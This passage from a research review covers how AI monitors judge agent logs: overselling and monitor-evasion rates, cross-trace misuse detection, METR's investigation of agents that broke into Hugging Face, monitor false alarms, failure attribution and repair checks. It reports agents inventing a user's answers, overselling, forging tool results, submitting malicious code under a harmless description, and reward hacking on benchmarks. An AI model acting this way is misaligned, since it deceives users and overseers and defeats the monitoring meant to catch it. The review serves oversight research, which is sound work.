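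Under the instructions for overselling, the judge first collects what the worker told the user, such as "all tests pass", and then searches the long log's tool results for evidence. If the worker never ran the tests, the claim is unsupported even though nothing contradicts it. An unsupported claim still counts as overselling if the worker apologizes later, but not if the same message includes an honest warning that names the specific gap.

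A case counts as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a severe case in which a worker had to ask a user about design decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The worker invented an answer each time and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. The paper also describes a milder case, in which a worker listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the worker couldn't see it. Under the judge's instructions, this counts as overselling, but as a close call and not severe, because the worker had written the link itself and the update had gone through.

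| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The right-hand column helps estimate how many severe verdicts were false alarms. A false-positive rate of 1% would explain about half of the severe verdicts for each behaviour in the public sessions. But it would also have produced around 36 for each behaviour in Transluce's own sessions, where the judges gave a handful at most. If the judges were equally reliable on the public sessions, nearly all the severe cases there were real. But the public sessions may contain more harmless behaviour that looks suspicious.

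GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only the cases that the judge had marked severe, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find cases the judge had missed. The true rates may therefore be higher than 2%. The results also can't show which coding agent behaves best, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Faults spread over many logs

Transluce's judges read one session at a time, but a monitor can find some faults only by comparing several. For example, two employees share a £35 lunch and each claims the full bill. The AI agent handling expenses approves the claims in separate runs, and neither log shows an error on its own.

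*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) studies misuse that is split across conversations. A person who wants to build ransomware might ask an AI in one conversation for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and in another for a web page that demands payment for the key. Each request might pass review on its own. The paper's system, Meerkat, groups similar records, then has an AI agent explore the groups, compare records and score how likely each record is to be part of a violation.

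In the hardest tests, six conversations that together served a harmful purpose were hidden in a collection of about 600. Stein and colleagues measured each monitor's average precision. For each harmful conversation, they calculated what share of the conversations ranked at or above it were harmful, then averaged those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.01. On harmful biology requests, a monitor that read each conversation separately scored close to zero, and Meerkat scored 0.142 with one of its models. Someone working down Meerkat's list would still read about six harmless conversations for every harmful one.

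The advantage was smaller for reward hacking, which a monitor can often detect from a single log. Simply giving an agent the whole collection to search often failed, especially when the collection was large. More computation helped on one difficult case. Meerkat did better than chance there in one run out of ten at the lowest reasoning setting and in five out of ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Because results varied so much between runs, a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the logs contain no problems.

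Meerkat also found problems that people had missed. Stein and colleagues ran it on 364 logs from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of AI agents. The entry's developers had given the agent files that, for at least two tasks, contained the exact answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results that relied on such files with those of another entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Meerkat found nearly four times as many cases of reward hacking as earlier audits had.

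### Investigating an incident with AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation that followed is a large real example of AI reading other AI's logs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and used roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the message board.

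The investigators divided the work into twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour in every transcript. In each stretch of text, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other "analysis agents" then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, looked up the context and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. For several sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

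METR reports that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed that some workers had forged the results of their own tool calls. After the investigators came across examples, they ran a sweep specifically for tampering, and follow-up work found at least 96 successful cases. The forgeries they found were small experiments and easy to spot. A more careful forgery could mislead a judge like Transluce's, which treats tool results as evidence of what happened.

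The analysis agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose log they were reading. One worker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent, running the same model, review the case. It showed the same bias, suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR worries that, as a result, its report may be too charitable to the agents or may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were.

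METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people couldn't have read so much in the time available. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data. He said the team was missing key parts of the story until almost the end, and concluded that no good methods exist yet for overseeing large groups of agents.

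Some of the trouble came from the choice of logs. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which they had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check coverage, they took random messages from the board and had an agent look for the transcript each came from. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. With the final set of transcripts, the agent traced 99 of 100 messages to a worker in the collection.

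That check worked because anyone can confirm whether a particular message appears in a particular transcript. The investigators could also test their software's estimates of when workers acted. They hid known times and predicted them from the others, with a typical error of about 12 seconds. They had no comparable test for the analysis agents' accounts of what a worker had intended, so they had to read the surrounding log themselves when they had time.

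## Why monitors flag work that is correct

In the physics study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly all the correct solutions and Fable 5 flagged very few, although both had the same text and instructions. Differences in ability presumably explain much of that gap, but the instructions, information and training that developers give a monitor can also lead it to flag correct work.

### Prompts that presume a fault

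Programming gives the clearest measurements, because running a program can show whether it works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. The models had to judge by reading the code, without running it. The functions came from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) with more than 700 tasks in total, each with a correct and a buggy version.

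One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to fix the code as well if its answer was no. The table gives the share of correct MBPP programs that each model rejected. (Jin and Chen call these rejections false negatives, because they treat approval as the positive verdict. For a monitor, they are false alarms.)

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
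|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |

Asking for an explanation had mixed effects. When the prompt also asked for a fix, every model had a higher false-positive rate than with the yes-or-no prompt on all three collections.

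The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so when a model answers straight away, writing the explanation can't have caused a rejection. The request alone must have shifted the verdict. The longest prompt includes instructions to explain a "no" and then repair the code, but none for what to do after a "yes", which may suggest that a "no" is expected. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation supported.

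On MBPP, the longest prompt cut the number of bugs GPT-4o missed from 19 to almost none, but raised its false alarms from 184 to 451. That is at least 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Half the programs in the set were buggy.

Some of the rejections may be reasonable, since a short description can allow several behaviours and the reference program has only one of them. This could inflate all the rates in the table, but it can't explain why the same model rejects many more of the same programs when only the prompt changes. All five models are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

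Some prompts explicitly tell a monitor to presume an error. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to search for prompts that would help a smaller model find errors in competition proofs. One of the twelve resulting prompts told the model to assume that a proof was incorrect until it was absolutely convinced otherwise. The false-positive rate of these prompts reached 37.3%. The sceptical prompt was the strictest of the twelve, but with it the model found the right error in only 108 of 140 faulty proofs.

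Presuming that the work is fine has the opposite effect. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, asked models to look for signs of poor design in code, and sometimes first told them that the code was certainly clean. Telling them this changed up to 72% of a model's verdicts.

Under neutral instructions, some monitors lean towards flagging work and others towards accepting it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of programs that grade answers for AI training, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another grader accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

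### Unclear standards and missing information

A monitor told to flag "anything wrong" with an expense claim might flag a misspelt restaurant name. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the company meant by "wrong". The same ambiguity arises in mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for open mathematical problems, including a critic that reviews solutions. The critic rejected one solution at every stage, but human referees later judged that solution correct up to minor revisions. The critic may have been right to reject it if a flaw that needs a minor revision counts as "wrong".

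Missing context can make correct work look faulty. Suppose a manager has approved a client dinner above the usual limit, but the monitor sees only the receipt and the policy. It would reasonably flag the expense. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in code review at OpenAI. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of a program, it found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Wrong information can cause false alarms too. Yeadon and colleagues made monitors reject sound solutions by giving them a wrong reference answer.

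Sometimes the monitor has all the information and objects to a defensible choice. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that an AI verifier rejected two solutions that used the same pattern of argument for several cases. This is a valid way to write a proof, but the verifier required the solutions to state the analogy between the cases more explicitly. The verifier was more often too lenient, accepting ten solutions that left out an important step.

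In Jin and Chen's study, 14.1% of the explanations for rejecting correct code relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. An expense monitor would make this mistake if it flagged a claim for lacking an itemised receipt when the policy accepts a card slip.

### Invented defects

A monitor can also report something that isn't in the record. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find out-of-place phrases, such as "dolphin choir", that researchers had planted in documents. Given large batches of documents, the model found only 4 of 144 planted phrases. It also confidently reported phrases that appeared in none of the documents. These had the same absurd style as the real ones, which suggests that the model had inferred what an answer should look like and made up phrases to match.

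A simple text search would expose those inventions, but a false claim about how a program behaves is harder to dismiss. Of the 4,190 explanations that Jin and Chen classified, 48.2% claimed broadly that the program's logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against each finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test disproved it. False reports like this take up software maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

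### CriticGPT and its successor

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied reports of nonexistent bugs using CriticGPT, a model trained to help people review code written by ChatGPT. They needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to add subtle ones to ChatGPT's answers and explain each as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were also asked to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict people's ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

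Critiques with more comments were more likely to include the real bug. They were also more likely to include invented bugs and nitpicks. The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It makes the critic start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, samples four ways to continue, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 critiques this produces, it picks the one with the highest total:

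$$\text{total} = \text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With $\lambda = 0.3$, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. Raising $\lambda$ therefore finds more real bugs but also produces more spurious ones, and it requires no retraining. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for reviewing ChatGPT's training data.

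Contractors who were given CriticGPT's comments to delete, edit or add to wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques also contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's. At a given level of completeness, they contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's did at any setting of $\lambda$.

The main tests used code that had bugs, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would criticise faultless code. In a separate test, the researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT alleged a problem, people agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second reviewer working without critiques gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers. CriticGPT found problems that people had missed, but most of its objections to these answers were minor or wrong.

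OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its Codex coding tools, puts precision before recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Their rule for when to comment is like Elkan's cost threshold, except that it also counts the effort of checking a comment, even a correct one. If $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, it is worth making when

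$$p > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false}}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is what a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the further damage from a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that would waste one minute isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

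OpenAI trained the reviewer for this purpose and kept it separate from the automated checks used to train models to write code, where too many false alarms are more acceptable. Users can also instruct the reviewer to report only critical problems or as many as possible. Trębacz and colleagues describe the loss of recall as modest but don't quantify it. Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to precision, because developers can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

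### Rewards for finding something

Training can teach an auditor to produce findings whether or not they are true. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Anthropic, 2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models by questioning them over several turns, rather than only reading a record. The researchers used instructions to plant a hidden behaviour in some of these models.

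The researchers first tried two simple rewards, one based on how concerning the auditor's results were and the other a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. With the first reward, it ended up pressing targets for confessions. A monitor that reads a finished record can't press the worker for a confession, but it can still overstate what the record shows.

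Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, but they still needed to mix in targets with no planted behaviour to keep false positives low. In the best version, these targets made up half of each training batch. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives held at 99.6 out of 100, and its audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

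### What the remedies cost

Clear definitions of error can reduce false alarms, and in one test they helped an AI judge catch far more errors without raising more false alarms. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about pictures and tested three prompts on the judge. When asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judge caught 31% of the explanations with a missing step and flagged 20% of the sound ones. When the prompt defined three types of error, the judge caught 79% and still flagged 20% of the sound ones.

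Telling the judge to look for missing steps raised the share of them it caught to 90%, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations and caught fewer errors of the other types. The definitions described exactly the errors the researchers had planted, an advantage a company wouldn't have. A narrow definition excludes some real faults by design. The system in *To Err Is Human* (2025) checks published AI papers only for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations and contradictions, so it would pass a badly chosen experiment with correct arithmetic.

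Developers can also require monitors to support each flag with testable evidence. Jin and Chen used the model's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It withdrew the flag if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. It kept the flag if only the fix passed. If both failed, the software fell back on the benchmark's tests and let the model reconsider up to twice.

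On MBPP, this cut the average false-positive rate from 69.0% to 28.9%. No model's recall fell by more than 2.5 percentage points on any of the three collections. That is a very good tradeoff, but the benchmark's tests largely define what counts as correct in this study, so a team that already had such tests could run them without using a monitor. With only AI-written tests, the improvement would probably be smaller.

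*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) makes evidence part of the training reward. A model that reviews a program gets a reward of 0.3 for calling it correct, whether or not it is. It gets $r$ for an input that makes a buggy program fail, and 0 for an invalid input. If $r$ is 1, flagging a program has a higher expected reward than passing it only when the model has more than a 30% chance of producing a valid input. This discourages the model from inventing bugs, but it also rewards the model for passing a program that it suspects is wrong but can't prove wrong.

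In the same project, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on both buggy and correct programs before reinforcement learning, so that it wouldn't learn to call everything buggy. Its false-positive rate fell from 29% to 20%, and its recall rose from 62% to 66%. The fine-tuning also gave the model practice at the task, so the correct programs may not explain all of the improvement. Still, neither this result nor Rosu and Wang's suggests that training on correct examples has to reduce recall.

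A validator that reviews existing flags, like the second pass in Anthropic's monitor for coding agents, can remove false alarms but can't add any catches, and it can discard many correct flags. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) measured the effect of adding a validator to a team of three AI reviewers. False alarms fell from 87.8% to 75.4% of comments, which roughly doubled precision, but the share of key bugs found fell by more than a third, from 31.1% to 20.0%.

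The losses can depend on how the validator works. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares three ways of filtering 848 possible security flaws in add-ons for AI agents.

| Filter | Precision | Share of real flaws kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that remove two coding patterns | 41.9% | 99.7% |
| AI judge that reads the surrounding lines | 60.0% | 90.5% |
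| AI judge that reads the whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

Reading the whole function instead of the surrounding lines raised precision by 6.5 points but lowered recall by 27 points. The researchers decided that none of these filters could replace people and reviewed every case by hand.

Naik and colleagues got better results by combining several independent verdicts. They ran a model twelve times on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. For the smaller models, this reduced both false alarms and misses compared with a single prompt, but it took more computation. These models often gave different verdicts on the same proof, and voting cancels out mistakes that vary from run to run. It can't remove a mistake that all the verdicts share, like the one about OpenSSL.

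Using a different model for the second opinion might help with shared mistakes, but the evidence is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. A review by that model in a fresh session and a review by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair didn't find significantly more than two reviews by the different model, so that model may have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify the records of the original model's reviews.

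## Locating the fault and repairing it

After the monitor correctly flags the expense worker's £73 payment, the company still has to find the step that went wrong, work out what the worker should have done there, rerun the job from that point and check that the new result is better. A repairer told only that the payment is wrong might cut it to £40 and leave the misread limit in place for the next claim.

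### The first error and the decisive one

The first false step in a log isn't always the one to repair. Suppose the worker also misread the trip's dates at step 2, then corrected itself at step 3. Step 2 is the first false step under the labelling rule in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. But correcting it wouldn't change the payment, whereas correcting the limit at step 4 would.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, would call step 4 the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The error is decisive if

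$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. The annotators read each log and judged what would have happened if the error had been corrected, rather than running the experiment that this definition describes. The definition also assumes that the agent makes no further mistakes after the correction, though a real agent may well make another.

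### Naming the step in agent logs

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents share a task, such as answering a question by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find both in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

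| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures average over short and long logs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The paper's summary attributes 53.5% and 14.2% to "the best method", but they come from different methods. Reading the whole log identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5%, but was worse than chance at finding the step. Reading one step at a time found the step in 14.2% of cases, less than three percentage points better than chance.

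Longer logs made the task much harder, and the three methods almost never named the right step in logs of 93 to 130 steps. They were more useful for finding patterns across many logs. For the one system with enough logs to compare, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which is enough for a developer to decide what to improve first.

Scores have risen since then. *FALAT* (2026), published in June, describes a method that searches a log by following how its steps depend on one another. The method identified the right step in 46.0% of the short logs and 29.1% of the long ones, compared with about 19% and 4% for random choice. It identified the right agent in 68.0% of the short logs and 73.0% of the long ones. When any answer within five steps of the right one counted as correct, its best score on the long logs was 53.4%.

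Newer models haven't made simple prompting reliable. *DeFA* (October 2026) tested the one-step-at-a-time method with three models on all 184 logs. The models named the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) found that commercial models only modestly outperformed much smaller open ones on the long logs. Better methods generally need either heavy computation or training logs with labelled steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

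Some of the apparent failures are probably disagreements about the labels. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some runs had tried several plans, each with its own fatal mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly, so either could be blamed. In seven logs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

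A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by planting the errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that failed as a result. The cause of each failure is therefore known, though planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes itself.

### Checking the log against rules

A developer can help a model find the decisive step by first giving it a list of the rules that the worker broke. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) automates making this list. It derives rules from the company's policy, the descriptions of the worker's tools and the log so far. It checks some rules with ordinary code and others with a language model, and lists each violation with its step number and the evidence. A judge model then reads the log and the list and names the decisive step.

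In one run, a shop's AI assistant told a customer there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a rule that the number must match the shop's product data, recounted the options and found a mismatch. For the expense worker, AgentRx might derive the rule that one day's meals can't total more than £40. The payment at step 6 would break that rule, and the judge would have to work back from there to step 4.

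Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs. The goal was to find the earliest failure from which the worker never recovered. The table shows how often GPT-5, as the judge, named the exact step of that failure with and without the list of violations.

| Type of run | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service for a shop | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-computing incidents | 80.2% | 81.7% |
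| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed runs from earlier collections | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The scores for cloud incidents are high partly because half of those runs had three steps or fewer. The web and file tasks typically took over 30 steps, and most of those runs contained several failures. The list helped most on the shop runs, possibly because they came with a written policy from which to derive rules, which the cloud and web runs lacked.

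A list of violations can also lead the judge to blame a symptom instead of the cause. In one web task, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Much later, a safety filter blocked one of its actions. The evidence AgentRx collected centred on the block, so the judge blamed the filter. A repairer acting on that diagnosis would have tried to get past the filter and still not had the PDF.

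### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the work

Blaming a failed run on a particular step implies that the run would have succeeded if that step had gone differently. Ma and colleagues tested such claims with DoVer, which changes the suspected step and reruns the task from there.

DoVer first splits the log into separate attempts, because agents often make a new plan and try again after failing. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspected step and proposes a change, either to the overall plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent gave to another agent. DoVer restores the system to its state just before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It tests each change three times, because the same agents can act differently on each run.

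A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two reruns but neither solved the task nor got appreciably closer. It counts as partly confirmed if they got closer without solving the task. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't follow the changed instruction.

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
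|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench web tasks | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a set of school-level maths problems, 49.0% of the reruns succeeded.

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, but the agent had already done so, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. A developer can therefore learn from a failed repair what the agent is missing.

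Ma and colleagues also tried letting the system criticise its finished answer and either revise it or continue for another round. This rescued none of the 26 failed GAIA runs of mixed difficulty. By the end of a long run, the original mistake may lie dozens of steps back, and much of the later work depends on it.

That comparison favours early intervention, but it doesn't show how often a failed run would succeed if someone restarted it from the same step without changing anything. Some of DoVer's successes may be due to the luck of another attempt, especially on the maths problems, where the system had solved more than nine in ten at the first attempt.

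A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. If DoVer told the expense worker at step 5 to pay £40, the payment would be correct, but the worker would still believe that the limit applied per meal. The researchers could count successes because the benchmarks came with correct answers, which a company usually doesn't have.

### Whether a passing check tests the repair

A repairer with no correct answer to compare with has to rely on its own checks, many of which would have passed before the repair. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different regions. The agent edits the code and tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the faulty code.

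To find out how often passing checks would also pass on the unrepaired code, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol repair bugs in 110 software tasks and recorded the checks it ran after its first edit. They then reran each check on the original faulty code and on the human developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. In 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a repair for which every comparable passing check also passed on the faulty code.

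These checks can still reveal that a repair has broken something else. A claim for a single £35 lunch should produce a £35 payment both before and after someone corrects the meal limit. But testing the correction itself requires a claim for two meals on the same day that together cost more than £40.

A check can also be too specific to one repair. Among the checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% failed on the developers' fix. A company that used those checks to screen other repairs would reject at least one correct solution, the developers' own.

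Xu and Wu then told the agent, after each passing check, whether the check also passed on the faulty code. The share of runs ending without any relevant evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for agents that received only a general reminder to think about their evidence. The share of successful repairs was similar, at 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder. So the feedback gave a reviewer better evidence about each repair without measurably improving the repairs. Adding that evidence to a statistical model that predicted which repairs would succeed raised the model's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.69.

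### Whether documented decisions help

To test directly whether a worker's written reasons help with repair, researchers could give the same repairer the same work with and without the reasons, then count the faults repaired and the correct decisions spoiled each time. Guan and colleagues made a comparison like this for detection when they hid the reasoning trace from some monitors. Barke and colleagues similarly had the same judge read the same logs with and without a list of violations. But AgentRx generated that list, so the result supports giving a judge checkable evidence and doesn't show whether the worker's own reasons would help.

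A plain account of what the worker did can expose many faults, even without reasons. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied faulty Python programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They translated each program into a structured description in plain language, mostly by fixed rules so that the translation wouldn't hide the faults. Two programmers then judged whether someone could recognise each fault from the description alone.

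The descriptions showed 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs and 169 of Claude's 203. For 86% to 91% of these, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it to see the error. Typical examples were a program that dropped records the user wanted to keep, and one that returned a default value when it should have reported an error. Most of the bugs that didn't show up involved misusing software libraries, such as choosing the wrong function or misunderstanding what a function returns. A description can state accurately which function the program calls, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell that it is the wrong one.

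The programmers could see the failing tests and error messages, so these figures measure how many faults a description contains, and ordinary readers would probably notice fewer. Nearly half of the visible bugs came from requests that left something unspecified, and a reader has to know what the user wanted to recognise those. Similarly, someone reading "approve each meal that costs £40 or less" can spot the expense worker's mistake only if they know that the limit is per day.

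Engineers at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, also found an AI's evidence more useful than its reasoning. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write reports on why overnight tests of the equipment had failed. Six practitioners assessed reports on two real failures. They valued the section that quoted relevant log entries because it gave them somewhere to start looking, even when they rejected the agent's conclusion. They found the section on the agent's reasoning steps unnatural and suggested hiding it at first.

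The practitioners also warned that a plausible but wrong diagnosis could keep influencing an investigation after they had set the report aside. If an agent describes part of a log as normal, an engineer may not look there. The study was small and had no independently established causes to compare with the diagnoses. The reports also gave the reasoning of the AI that investigated the failure, and engineers might find the reasoning of the system that caused it more useful.

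A reasoning trace can sometimes show what kind of repair a worker needs. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studied models that obeyed a user's request when it conflicted with a higher-priority instruction from the system's operator. The traces showed whether a model had overlooked the operator's instruction, had identified it but given priority to the user, or had resolved the conflict correctly but then written an answer that broke the rule. A reminder of the instruction might help with an oversight, while a model that has already identified the rule may need a check on its final answer. The paper didn't test whether showing the trace to a repairer led to better repairs.

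Records of how a system repairs its answers can help the people who maintain it. In *RagHarnessDebugger*, Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about confidentiality agreements, checks its answers and sometimes replaces them. It records every candidate answer, the evidence behind it and the decision to accept or reject it. In development tests of a revised version, the system had correct replacements for 66 wrong answers but failed to use 51 of them. The records showed where those replacements were lost, often because the rule for accepting a replacement had blocked them. A log of final answers would have shown only that the answers stayed wrong. But nobody tried to improve the same system without these records, so the study doesn't measure how much they helped.

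The format of the record may also matter. On the longer Who&When logs, Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the faulty step from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short version of the annotators' instructions. Because they made both changes together, the numbering may account for only part of the gain, but it takes almost no effort.

### Repairs that spoil correct work

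A repairer can correct a wrong decision, but if it acts on a false alarm, it can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, measured both effects with two small, fairly old language models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then read the other's reasoning and could change its own answer.

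| Model and subject | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, cybersecurity | 35 of 58 | 20 | 1 |
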